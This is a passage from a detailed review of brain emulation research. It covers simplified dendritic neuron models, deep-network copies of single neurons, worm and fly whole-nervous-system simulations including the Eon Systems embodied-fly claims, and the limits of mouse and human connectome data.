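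The test case was Hay and colleagues' model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, which was reduced from 642 compartments to 50. With 10,000 randomly active synapses, the detailed cell fired 11.8 times a second and the reduced one 11.3. Their SPIKE-synchronisation, roughly the share of spikes that have a partner in the other spike train, was 0.8. Simulating 50 seconds of activity took 2,906 seconds for the detailed cell and 69 for the reduced one, or 58 times slower than real time compared with 1.4 times. The speedup ranged from 40-fold to 250-fold and grew with the number of synapses. The reduced cell could still fire a calcium spike when inputs to its top and bottom coincided, though it was somewhat too excitable.

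The reduction did worst with NMDA channels at low firing rates. Synchronisation was poor unless the cell fired more than about 7 times a second. Two of the three median firing rates given earlier for layer 5 pyramidal cells are well below that, so the reduction works least well in the range where many of these cells normally operate.

The cause is averaging across branches. Suppose five branches share one compartment of the cylinder, and a cluster of inputs drives one branch to −20 mV while the others stay at −70 mV. By the magnesium formula given earlier, half the NMDA channels on the active branch are free of magnesium block. At the average voltage of −60 mV, only 8 percent would be. Amsalem and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who needs such local events should model the full tree. *DendroTweaks, an interactive approach for unraveling dendritic dynamics* (2025) extends the method so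 that a modeller can choose how much of the branching to keep.

### A deep network that copies one cell

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) replaced the biophysical model entirely with artificial neural networks. They simulated the same layer 5 cell under random synaptic input, then trained the networks to predict its voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond, from the input alone. The size of the network needed for a good fit gave a rough measure of the cell's complexity.

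| Cell to copy | Network that fitted well | AUC for spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neuron | 1 hidden unit | 0.997 |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA channels | 1 layer of 128 units | 0.991 |
| Layer 5 cell with NMDA channels | 7 layers of 128 channels | 0.991 |

The AUC is the probability that the network rates a random millisecond with a spike as more likely to contain one than a random millisecond without. The scores are high, but because silent milliseconds vastly outnumber those with spikes, a false-alarm rate of 0.2 percent would still add about two false spikes per second, some of them close in time to real ones. For the full cell, the network also explained 94.6 percent of the variance in voltage at the cell body, and it ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model.

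NMDA channels account for most of the network's depth. When they were removed from the cell model, the network's weights for synapses on the uppermost dendrites were almost zero, even though the cell still fired occasional calcium spikes there. A network with only four hidden units was enough to model a single branch with nine NMDA synapses.

People have used this result on both sides of the argument. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the institute where the work was done, reports that copying one neuron takes 600 to 900 artificial point neurons, which makes a cortical cell look like a powerful computer. But the copy takes little compute to run, which suggests that an emulation might not need the cable equation. The network's size is only an upper bound, because better training or a different design might find a smaller one. It also measures what the cell can do under random input, not how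 much of that capacity a brain uses.

The copying works for circuits too. In *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan (2022) used artificial networks that reproduced the nonlinear response of NMDA channels, including the extra boost when two inputs arrive close together. In *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry*, Davison and Appukuttan (2022) see this as a possible way to simulate large circuits efficiently.

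A deep-network copy of a cell is still a simulation in the roadmap's narrow sense, at least within the cell. Its hidden units don't correspond to channels or branches, so no part of it can be changed to represent the effect of a channel-blocking drug. To copy the cell without NMDA channels, Beniaguev and colleagues trained a new network on new simulations. Retraining is practical for one drug and one cell type, but it requires a detailed model that already predicts the drug's effect.

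### Whether dendrites change what a network does

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have moved from single cells to networks, with mixed results. In *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify images using neurons with and without dendritic compartments. Both kinds of neuron had the same number of connections. The compartments improved accuracy in small networks, but little of this advantage remained with 64 neurons and 1,200 connections each. Arranging 120 compartments in four successive levels gave no consistent benefit over attaching them all directly to the cell body, at least on clean images.

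The results also depended on how inhibition worked. In some networks it was subtracted from excitation, and in others it acted by shunting, which divides the response much as an open conductance does. Deeper trees with shunting performed better on noisy images, while subtraction performed better when the strength of the whole input changed a lot. Because the model neurons have no spikes and no cable equation, the study tests whether compartments are useful for computing and provides little evidence about any particular piece of cortex.

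In *Field-theoretic approach to compartmental neuronal networks*, Teasley and Ocker (2025) analysed simple networks of layer 5 cells that can fire calcium spikes in their upper dendrites. Such a network can stay for a while in one of several states, some with active dendrites and some with silent ones. Classic theories of network activity can't represent these states because they assume point neurons with at most one type of spike. In *A NEST-based framework unlocks massively parallel simulation of networks of multi-compartment neurons*, calcium dynamics in the upper dendrites let a network link a sensory input to its context after a single presentation. Both studies used heavily simplified dendrites. If their results carry over to real cortex, a few well-chosen compartments might be enough for some purposes.

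*A connectome manipulation framework for the systematic and reproducible study* (2025) reports replacing the wiring among excitatory cells in the detailed rat cortex model with progressively simpler versions. The spontaneous activity of layer 4 excitatory cells then depended more on input from inside the network, even though the simplified wiring was otherwise equivalent.

The usual theoretical argument for dendrites is that they let a neuron compute exclusive or, which means responding to input X or input Y but not to both. A neuron that only adds up excitation can't do this, because if either input is enough to make it fire, both together are too. *Dendrites and Efficiency* (2023) reviews experiments in which dendritic calcium channels make it possible, since their spikes are largest for inputs near threshold and shrink for stronger ones. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling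 human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) reports that a model human cell from layers 2 and 3 can produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell.

A network of point neurons can compute exclusive or with an extra cell or two, which is enough if the goal is to perform a task. In an emulation, however, each model neuron represents a real one and the connectome fixes their number, so extra cells can't be added. If a real cell computes exclusive or in its dendrites, its model must compute it too, though it can use any equations that do so.

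### What the tests could have missed

On an optimistic reading, the four experiments show that most dendritic detail is unnecessary for reproducing spiking. Point neurons preserved the overall states of a cortical network and the firing rates of visual cortex, and a model with 50 compartments reproduced most of the behavior of one with 642. Amsalem and colleagues add that inputs to cells in a large circuit are probably scattered fairly randomly rather than tightly clustered on one branch, in which case local dendritic spikes would matter less.

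Firing rates, however, are a poor way to detect the loss of dendrites, as Rimehaug and colleagues found when they moved synapses in the Allen model. Dendrites can also matter when input is random. Farinella, Ruedt and colleagues (2014), in *Glutamate-Bound NMDARs Arising from In Vivo-like Network Activity Extend Spatio-temporal Integration*, found in a layer 5 cell model that background excitation made inputs to the upper dendrites combine over longer times and distances, although inhibition partly reversed this. A reduction that works in one state of the network may therefore fail in another, as Rössert and colleagues' did at low current. *An in silico framework for dissecting the mechanistic origins* (2026) makes the same point about reduced models in general, whose proper mathematical form may depend on the conditions in the animal.

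None of the four experiments included learning. Whether a synapse strengthens can depend on the voltage and calcium in the dendrite around it, but synapses that have all been moved to the cell body share one voltage. A simplified model could therefore fire like the detailed one at first and diverge from it after a week of experience. Tools for testing this are only now appearing. *Plastic Arbor* (2026) demonstrates memory recall in a network of multi-compartment cells with plastic synapses, but each cell consists of only a few cylinders.

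Drugs and neuromodulators raise a similar problem. In the motor cortex model, noradrenaline reduces the current Ih, which a point neuron lacks. Modellers could refit the point neuron to behave as if noradrenaline were present, but they could not have used it to predict the effect.

Based on this evidence, I think that the optimists are right about average spiking near the state used to fit the models, and that nobody has yet tested the rest of their claim.

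### A model as the yardstick

Three of the four experiments compared the simplified models only with the detailed ones. A score of 0.8 means that 80 percent of spikes agree with those of Hay and colleagues' model, which gets some of the real cell's firing wrong. If the detailed model lacks a mechanism, such as a neuromodulator or a type of dendritic channel, removing detail can't show that the mechanism matters. A mismatch is just as hard to interpret. For example, correlations faded faster in the point-neuron network than in the detailed one, but the comparison doesn't show which network behaves more like a rat's brain.

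The Allen twin only partly avoids this problem. Billeh and colleagues also compared both versions with data from mice, but they had tuned both to match firing rates. Fitting point neurons directly to recorded cells doesn't solve the problem either, because experimenters usually inject the current at the cell body.

A fairer comparison would fit a detailed model and a simple one to the same recordings, then test how well each predicts an experiment not used for fitting, such as blocking NMDA channels or silencing the input to the upper dendrites. This would show whether the detailed model's extra parameters improve its predictions. Zanichelli and colleagues propose starting with small animals, in which researchers could collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual and find out which details a faithful model needs before measuring them in a mouse.

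## Whole nervous systems of the worm and the fly

Modellers can wire nearly every neuron from a traced connectome, without the statistical guesswork used in the cortical models, only in very small animals. Researchers published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986 and that of the adult fly brain in 2024. Although the worm's wiring has been known for decades, Schons describes the behaviour of today's worm models as limited and often inaccurate, which suggests that wiring and standard neuron equations are not enough. Yet a model of the much larger fly brain, made of identical point neurons, has correctly predicted the results of many experiments on living flies.

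### What the worm's wiring diagram leaves open

The 1986 map took 15 years to make and combined images from five worms, including a larva and a male. It lists about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions. To simulate the network, a modeller also has to know whether each synapse excites or inhibits, how strongly it acts, and how each neuron turns its input into output. Most of this information is missing for the worm.

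The worm is hard to simulate partly because most of its neurons don't seem to spike. If a model of a spiking neuron has a voltage 2 millivolts too high but still below threshold, the next cell receives nothing, as it should. A neuron with graded signals releases more or less neurotransmitter as its voltage changes, so each error passes to the next cell. Channel densities and synaptic strengths therefore need to be more accurate, and experimenters have measured very few of them. To patch a worm neuron, they have to cut through the animal's tough outer layer and hold it still, and they can record only one or a few cells at a time. OpenWorm, the longest-running worm simulation project, fills many of the gaps with data on similar channels in other species, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

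Calcium imaging records more cells, but it samples them slowly. One of the larger data sets covers about 60 freely moving worms, with roughly 150 head neurons in each. The microscope took 1.7 images per second for 16 minutes per animal. No published data set covers 90 percent of the worm's neurons at once.

Neurons also send signals outside the synapses. In 2023, experimenters activated worm neurons one by one with light while imaging the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results often differed from predictions based on the wiring. One reason is that neurons release neuropeptides, small chains of amino acids that can act on distant cells with the right receptors. Biologists have identified 461 matching pairs of worm peptides and receptors, but Zanichelli and colleagues know of no simulation that includes them. This is probably the most serious gap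 in the wiring-based approach, because even a perfect map of the synapses would not close it.

As many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Nobody knows how much this affects behaviour, but a model that takes its wiring from one worm, its ion channels from a second and its activity from sixty others may not match any of them.

### OpenWorm and c302

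OpenWorm began in 2011 as an open project to simulate the whole worm, including its body. The project models the nervous system with c302, a Python program named after the 302 neurons of the adult hermaphrodite. The user picks a set of neurons and a level of detail, and c302 writes the network as NeuroML files.

| Level | Neurons | Chemical synapses | Gap junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Integrate-and-fire | Triggered by spikes | Triggered by spikes |
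| B | Integrate-and-fire, with an extra variable for recent activity | Triggered by spikes | Electrical |
| C | One compartment with ion channels | Triggered by spikes, or continuous in version C1 | Electrical |
| D | Many compartments, with each cell's traced shape | Triggered by spikes, or continuous in version D1 | Electrical |

The continuous synapses suit the worm's graded signals better. The models come in several levels of detail because nobody knew how much the worm's behaviour depends on. The project's 2014 paper, *OpenWorm*, describes a neuron, RIA, whose shape matters. Calcium signals in different parts of the cell encode head movements, and a point neuron can't represent that. Shape may not matter in other neurons.

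Level D is less detailed than it looks because all the neurons share one set of channel parameters and all the muscles share another, as *c302* explains. The neurons differ only in shape, position and connections. A synapse counts as inhibitory if the sending cell releases the neurotransmitter GABA and as excitatory otherwise. *c302* describes this rule as a first approximation.

They tested the program on forward crawling, using level C1 with 39 neurons and 96 muscle cells. Real worms crawl by passing a wave of muscle contraction from head to tail. The simulated muscles produced such a wave over five seconds, but the modellers put much of it in by hand. They injected a rhythmic current into the head muscles, a steady current into the two neurons that command forward movement, and periodic pulses into the first motor neurons of the chain. They also added excitatory links between neighbouring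 motor neurons to stand in for the stretch sensors that detect bending further forward. For this circuit they gave all synapses equal weight and overrode their own rule for which synapses excite and which inhibit, so that some neurons that don't release GABA inhibited their targets. They say these choices need experimental testing. The simulation shows that a circuit of this kind can pass a wave along, but it gives little evidence that the real one works this way.

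OpenWorm then uses the calcium levels in the simulated muscles to drive a simulated body in fluid. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, information flows only from the nervous system to the body, so the simulated worm can't sense its own movement and the added links have to make up for the missing feedback.

### BAAIWorm

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, closed this loop. It uses cell shapes and other parts from OpenWorm but models the neurons in far more detail. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it has 136 neurons, divided into compartments shorter than 2 µm, with 14 types of ion channel.

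The modellers compared five of these neurons with patch-clamp recordings and assigned parameters to the other 131 by functional group. They then optimised the properties of the synapses so that the network's activity resembled calcium imaging data. The optimisation was not constrained by each neuron's known transmitter, so a synapse in the model may excite where the real one inhibits.

Zhao and colleagues scored the result by comparing correlation matrices, which give a number between −1 and 1 for how closely each pair of neurons rises and falls together. The mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical entry is off by about 0.28, the square root of that figure. A pair of neurons whose true correlation is 0.5 could easily come out at 0.2 or 0.8. Because the procedure had adjusted the synapses to reproduce this kind of activity, the score is better evidence of how well the model was fitted than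 of how well it predicts.

The body model consists of 3,341 small tetrahedra and 96 muscles. It moves through a simplified model of water and runs in real time at 30 frames per second. Sensory neurons respond to an attractive chemical, the network drives the muscles, and the movement changes the concentration that the sensory neurons detect. The simulated worm's only behaviour is to swim towards the source in a zigzag, as real worms do.

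Zhao and colleagues also found that removing the neurons' branches, the chemical synapses or the gap junctions disrupted activity across the network and impaired forward motion. Removing the branches may have had this effect because neurons' shape matters, or because the optimisation had tuned the synapses to a network with branches. Tuned models tend to break when they lose a part. Rössert and colleagues avoided this problem in the Blue Brain model by refitting each cell when they simplified it. Until someone refits BAAIWorm without branches, we can't conclude from these removals that a simpler model of the worm would fail.

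BAAIWorm is currently the most detailed worm model, but it includes only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons. That is 45 percent of the nervous system, half the threshold for a whole-brain model. The c302 models that cover all 302 neurons contain almost no measured detail.

### Other ways to model a worm

Artificial neural networks trained on recordings don't need the missing parameters. In 2024, Simeon's group pooled calcium imaging from 284 worms and trained several kinds of network to forecast the next moment of activity. The networks predicted activity fairly well for up to about 20 seconds. The group estimated that extending the forecast from 20 time steps to 180 would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Like the foundation model of mouse visual cortex, such a network is a simulation in the narrow sense.

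A newer approach is to collect the scattered worm data in one place before modelling. *CeDNe* (Moza and Zhang, 2025) is an open-source framework that combines the connectome, gene activity, the map of neuropeptides and their receptors, and whole-brain imaging in a single graph. Users can simulate the network's dynamics and fit them to data, which makes it easier to test whether adding peptide signals improves a model. CeDNe is a toolkit for building worm models and does not itself provide a complete simulation of the worm.

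In 2023 another group proposed measuring the input-output function of every worm neuron by systematically perturbing the nervous system, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. The results would provide much of the information missing from the wiring diagram, but Zanichelli and colleagues found no public budget or funding plan for the project.

### A whole fly brain of identical neurons

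Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, made nearly the opposite choices from Zhao's group. They modelled 127,400 neurons of the fly brain, and gave every one the same leaky integrate-and-fire equations:

T · dv/dt = g − (v − Vrest)

τ · dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, Vrest is −52 mV, and g is the input from synapses, in millivolts. The membrane time constant T is 20 ms, and the synaptic input fades with a time constant τ of 5 ms. A neuron spikes when v reaches −45 mV. After a delay of 1.8 ms, g in each of its targets rises by 0.275 mV times the number of synapses between the two cells, or falls by that amount if the spiking neuron is inhibitory. Shiu and colleagues determined which neurons are inhibitory from a machine-learning prediction of each neuron's neurotransmitter.

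The 0.275 mV value is the only free parameter, and the others came from earlier fly studies. Solving the equations shows that a single input through one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 mV. A resting neuron therefore needs about 160 excitatory synapses to act at once to make it spike, or fewer if they act repeatedly.

No neuron in the model fires until the user makes some of them fire. Shiu and colleagues made the sugar-sensing taste neurons fire at 10 to 200 spikes per second and looked at which other neurons responded. The number that responded rose from 45 at the lowest rate to 455 at the highest. They included MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. When only the sugar-sensing neurons on one side were activated, the MN9 on the opposite side responded more strongly, which fits the way flies bend the proboscis towards food.

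A control shows that this response depends on the wiring. With the measured connection weights, driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second activated MN9 in every run. When the team shuffled the weights at random among the connections, MN9 was activated in 1 run out of 100.

The researchers then tested the model on living flies using optogenetics. This technique genetically modifies chosen neurons to make light-sensitive proteins, so that light can switch those neurons on or off.

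| Question | Prediction of the model | Result in flies |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 106 cell types in the feeding area make the proboscis extend when active? | 11 do, 95 don't | Right for 10 of the 11 and 91 of the 95 |
| Does silencing a given cell type reduce the response to water? | Yes for 6, no for 5 | Right for 5 of the 6 and 4 of the 5 |
| What do the taste neurons labelled by the receptor Ir94e do? | Suppress feeding, but not when the sugar is strong | Both parts correct |
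| Which of two groups of touch neurons on the antenna strongly drives a key grooming neuron? | Only one, although both connect to it | Correct |

The Ir94e result is the most impressive, because earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to food. The grooming result also isn't obvious from the connectome, because the two groups make similar numbers of synapses on the grooming neuron (103 and 78). In the model, the weaker group also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect. Nobody has yet tested that explanation in a fly.

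Of the 164 predictions that the team could check, 91 percent were correct. This figure slightly overstates how well the model predicts, because 106 of the 164 came from the proboscis screen, where most cell types have no effect on the proboscis. Predicting "no" every time would have scored 87 percent on the screen, against 95 percent for the model. More informatively, the model identified 10 of the 14 types that did extend the proboscis, with one false alarm. Outside the screen, it was right 84 percent of the time, which is still striking for a model with one free parameter.

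The failures seem to come from mechanisms the model leaves out. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis but has no effect in the model. Phantom inhibits a neuron that in turn inhibits part of the feeding pathway, so in a fly it probably works by lifting that inhibition. Every neuron in the model is silent at rest, so there is no inhibition to lift. Another cell type, Usnea, matters for feeding in flies but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that it acts through neuropeptides. When they disabled a gene in Usnea that flies need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as though Usnea itself had been silenced.

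The team didn't expect the model's absolute firing rates to be right, and says its timing may be poor too. The model leaves out gap junctions, non-spiking neurons and hunger. It also represents every neuron as the same kind of cell, so it falls short of even a minimal brain emulation.

### More detailed models of the fly

A few groups have built more detailed models, mostly of parts of the brain. In 2022, before the full connectome existed, Higuchi's group used Hodgkin–Huxley equations to model about 15 percent of the fly's neurons, inferring the connections from how close the cells lay to one another. Zanichelli and colleagues say that such models had limited power to predict what specific neurons do. A simpler model with real wiring has thus been more useful than one with ion channels and inferred wiring, although the two differ in too many ways for a clean comparison.

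Lappalainen's group modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system, with 64 cell types. The neurons don't spike, and each type has its own time constant, resting voltage and synaptic strengths. The group had no measurements for most of these, so it kept the wiring fixed and trained the network to detect motion in film clips. Shiu and colleagues count 734 free parameters in the model. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, the model's predictions matched neural recordings across dozens of experiments. In a note for Machine Learning for Science (2024), the group says its breakthrough came from working out what to remove, including complex synapses. The group also lists neuromodulation and glial cells among the things its model lacks.

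Models of the fly's sense of smell provide some evidence the other way. *A lightweight data-driven spiking neuronal network model of Drosophila olfactory nervous system* (2024) reports that earlier models built from simplified integrate-and-fire neurons failed to reproduce several features of real activity, such as the rhythmic firing that odours cause in some cell types but not others. But the earlier modellers had not fitted their neurons to data on each cell type, so better-fitted point neurons might have been enough. No published model seems to combine the whole fly connectome with branching neurons that have measured ion channels.

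### The embodied fly of March 2026

In March 2026 the San Francisco startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom dust off its antennae, and eats, with a simulated brain flickering beside it. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote that they had uploaded a fruit fly. *Startup Eon Systems demonstrates first multi-behavioral brain emulation* (Nemitz, 2026) repeated the claim that this was a real copy of a biological brain and not an animation.

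Eon's own technical account is much more modest. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a combination of existing parts. The brain is the model by Shiu, who had joined the company. The body is NeuroMechFly, a physical simulation with 87 joints that other researchers built from X-ray scans of a fly. Every 15 ms, the program passes information between the two:

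1. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, make the matching sensory neurons fire.
2. The brain model runs for 15 ms.
3. The program reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain, and turns it into instructions such as "turn" or "walk faster".
4. The body carries out the instructions for 15 ms, which changes what the fly senses.

In Eon's virtual fly, two pairs of neurons steer, another sets the walking speed, and MN9 triggers feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Ready-made controllers, trained to imitate the movements of real flies, move the legs instead of the brain model. Eon's team chose by hand how strongly each neuron's firing affects the body. The team also added a version of Lappalainen's visual model, but calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little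 influence on what the fly does. The virtual fly has no learning, no hormones and almost no internal states such as hunger, and escape from threats works only in the brain model without a body.

The announcement, reproduced in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, says that the brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95 percent accuracy. That matches its 101 correct predictions out of 106 in the proboscis screen. Over all 164 predictions, the same model scored 91 percent. Both scores are from before the model had a body. Eon's account gives no score for how closely the embodied fly's movements match those of a real fly.

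Critics objected mainly to the word "uploaded". Eon left out the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, which turns commands from the brain into leg movements in a real fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggests that the video would look much the same if three rules replaced the whole connectome: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. By that definition, though, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon used it, as was any earlier model with some real wiring.

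Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, says in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that he told the company not to make the claim without very good evidence. Shiu says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

### When a body makes a good test

In response to Eon, Bing Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly body. They used deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to teach an artificial network to translate worm motor neuron activity into fly leg movements. The combined model walked, so the fact that a virtual fly body walks is weak evidence that a fly's brain controls it.

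How far this applies to Eon depends on how the company connected brain to body. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning, while Eon says its team set the connections by hand and mentions reinforcement learning as an alternative. If Eon is right, no trained translator could have hidden the brain model's faults. Even then, the rules in the critics' thought experiment would produce the same video, because the ready-made controllers supply most of the skill.

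An embodied model becomes a real test if researchers compare it with the right controls. The simplest would be to shuffle the model's connection weights, as Shiu and colleagues did in a model without a body. If the simulated fly still found its food and groomed itself, the connectome would have no visible effect on those behaviors. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggests replacing the connectome with a random network, which would test the same thing. Researchers could also silence the same neuron in the model and in living flies, and compare how each one walks. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation research, argues that testers also need to check the model's internal activity, for instance whether its circuits produce the same rhythms as real ones.

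The body also helps control behaviour. A worm's stretch sensors help pass the wave of bending along its body. In June 2026, a map of the fly's entire nervous system appeared in *Nature*, and The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* reports that much of the control of behaviour lies in local circuits distributed through the body. A model that contains only the brain needs a substitute for those circuits, and Eon's substitute was trained on the same behaviour that the model then displayed.

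### Why the fly's success may not carry over to mammals

The fly model is good evidence that wiring and the sign of each synapse matter more than anything inside a neuron for predicting which cells pass a signal on, in the short pathways from sense to muscle that produce innate behaviours. A strong connection usually has the expected effect, whether or not the model includes the cell's branches.

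The worm's wiring was a poorer predictor in a similar test, in which experimenters activated neurons one at a time and recorded where the signal went. The fly result may therefore not generalise, even to simpler animals. The worm result also suggests that modelling its neurons with more compartments would not have helped much while the peptides were missing and the channels were guesses.

A mouse brain differs from a fly brain in two ways that the fly model handles poorly. The mouse cortex is never silent, and much of its inhibition restrains cells that are already active. The fly model fails to capture this kind of inhibition, as the Phantom neurons showed. Mouse dendrites can also produce their own spikes, which a point neuron can't represent.

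Testing is harder in a mouse as well. The same recognisable types of neuron recur from fly to fly, and geneticists can switch on many of these types separately. This let Shiu and colleagues check a connectome from one fly against experiments on others. The mouse cortex has cell types too, but much of what a cortical neuron responds to depends on its location and on what the animal has learned, and no neuron in a second mouse corresponds to it exactly. Testing a mouse model at the same resolution would probably require the wiring and the activity of the same mouse.

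The fly is still the best animal for finding out which details matter, because researchers have already tested a set of model predictions in it. Modellers could give the neurons a resting level of activity, then peptide signals, then branches, and see which addition corrects the 15 or so failed predictions without making the others wrong.

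## Biological data the models lack

The fly model worked as well as it did because Shiu and colleagues could look up which neuron connects to which. No such map exists for a whole mouse brain. The largest piece of mouse brain with both traced wiring and recorded activity measures about a cubic millimetre, less than 1/400 of the brain, and is the closest existing data to what a mouse emulation would start from.

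### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the MICrONS project (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) recorded neural activity and mapped wiring in the same tissue. The team showed films to one mouse while a microscope recorded calcium signals from an estimated 75,909 excitatory neurons in four visual areas. They then cut the tissue into 27,972 slices about 40 nanometres thick. People watched the cutting machine around the clock for 12 days, because losing several slices in a row could have ruined the tracing. Five electron microscopes took six months to photograph the slices, producing 2 petabytes of images. Software then traced more than 200,000 cells and found 524 million synapses. In samples that people checked by hand, 96 percent of the detected synapses were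 real, and the software had found 89 percent of the real ones.

The software traced dendrites well and assigned 99 percent of input synapses to the right cell. Axons are thinner, and the program often lost track of them or joined two cells together, so people have to correct them one by one. An axon needs between 100 and 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 axon edits a week. By September 2024, 1,433 neurons had proofread axons, which is 1.7 percent of the 84,035 neurons that the team had separated from their neighbours. Proofreading the rest would take one full-time person between 300 and 4,000 years.

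Building a network model requires knowing which two cells each synapse connects. For most of the 524 million synapses in the map, it reliably identifies the receiving cell but not the sending one. Even after an axon has been proofread, some of the cells it targets can remain unknown. One proofread cell made 1,412 output synapses, a quarter of them on fragments of dendrite that nobody had connected to a cell body.

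The activity data are also incomplete. The team recorded the neurons in 14 sessions over about a week, so the neurons were never all recorded at the same time. Experts then had to match the recorded cells to the traced ones, which they did by hand for 15,439 neurons. Automatic matching covers about 37,000 and agrees with the experts 83 percent of the time.

### Human tissue and the male fly

In 2024 a group from Harvard and Google published a reconstruction of a similar volume of human cortex, which surgeons had removed from a patient with epilepsy. It contains about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Most pairs of connected neurons shared a single synapse, but a few shared dozens. Nobody had recorded the activity of these cells, so researchers can use the sample to test a model's wiring but not its behaviour.

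Mapping of the fly is much further along. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps the brain and nerve cord of a male. The connectome has 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 2026), or about half an hour per neuron.

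The male map includes the nerve cord, so a modeller could use it to follow a signal from the eyes to the legs. The brain-and-cord map in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) would also allow this. Just under 5 percent of the neurons in the male brain are absent or different in females, but they make so many connections that 12 percent of the male's neurons differ in wiring. A model built from a female brain could therefore predict a male's grooming correctly but not his courtship.

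### What the electron microscope does not show

An electron microscope image shows membranes in greyscale. It reveals where a synapse is and how large it is, but very little about which receptors the synapse contains, which ion channels are in the membrane, or how many of each there are. A detailed model needs this information to set its conductances.

Researchers can infer some of this information. Larger synapses tend to be stronger, so researchers use contact area to estimate strength. For the fly, Shiu and colleagues used transmitter predictions based on the appearance of each neuron's synapses. FlyWire, the project that traced the female fly brain, has assigned a dominant transmitter to most of the brain's 139,255 neurons. No comparable method gives the density of a potassium channel along a dendrite.

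In expansion microscopy, researchers soak tissue in a gel that swells and stretches it up to twenty times in each direction. An ordinary light microscope can't separate objects closer than about 200 nanometres, but after a twentyfold expansion that limit corresponds to 10 nanometres of original tissue. Researchers can then use fluorescent labels to mark chosen proteins, such as receptors, in the same sample they use to map the wiring. But a twentyfold expansion also makes the tissue's volume 8,000 times larger, so a microscope would have to scan about three and a half litres of gel to image a whole mouse brain.

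Protein labels can also help trace neurons. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, makes each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which acts as a barcode. Twenty proteins, each either present or absent, give about a million combinations, so software can recognise two distant fragments as parts of one cell.

A label shows that a protein is present, but a modeller still has to convert the label's brightness into a conductance. Schons also warns that an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds of labels instead of a few.

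### Tests of wiring inferred from overlap

Without a traced brain, modellers infer wiring from the shapes of neurons, as the Blue Brain Project did. The simplest method is Peters' rule, which predicts connections solely from the overlap between neurons' branches. Motta, Berning and colleagues (2019) tested it in *Dense connectomic reconstruction in layer 4 of the somatosensory cortex*, using a block of mouse cortex of about a two-thousandth of a cubic millimetre. Nearly 100 student annotators spent about 4,000 hours correcting the tracing.

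For each of 6,979 axons, Motta and colleagues measured how much membrane of five kinds of target, such as cell bodies and upper dendrites, lay within a given distance. They checked how well this predicted the targets the axon actually connected to. Within 1 to 5 micrometres, the surroundings explained between 16 and 90 percent of the variation among excitatory axons. At 10 to 20 micrometres, the prediction was much worse. The longer distance matters more in practice, because modellers who combine neurons traced under light microscopes in different animals can align them only to within about 10 to 20 micrometres. Motta and colleagues concluded that inferring circuits this way is implausible.

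Motta and colleagues found that many axons favour one kind of target more often than expected by chance. Reimann and colleagues repeated the analysis on the Blue Brain model of rat cortex and found the same pattern, although the model's algorithm ignores the kind of target. The proportions were similar except for an excess of synapses on upper dendrites. The pattern arises because the algorithm keeps or removes contacts between two cells as a group, so an axon that keeps three contacts with one cell body looks like an axon that prefers cell bodies. This part of Motta and colleagues' evidence therefore does not count against the model, but their finding about distance still does.

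The model did worse when compared with the MICrONS data. *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex*, a study of one column of the MICrONS tissue, sorted inhibitory cells into four classes by what they connect to. Reimann and colleagues looked for the same connection preferences in their model.

| Class of inhibitory cell | Did overlap reproduce its targets? | Contacts the algorithm had to delete to match |
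|---|---|---|
| Targets outer dendrites | Yes | None |
| Targets cell bodies and nearby dendrites | No | 97% of those elsewhere |
| Targets other inhibitory cells | No | 96.5% of those on excitatory cells |
| Makes sparse, single contacts | No | About 95% of repeat contacts |

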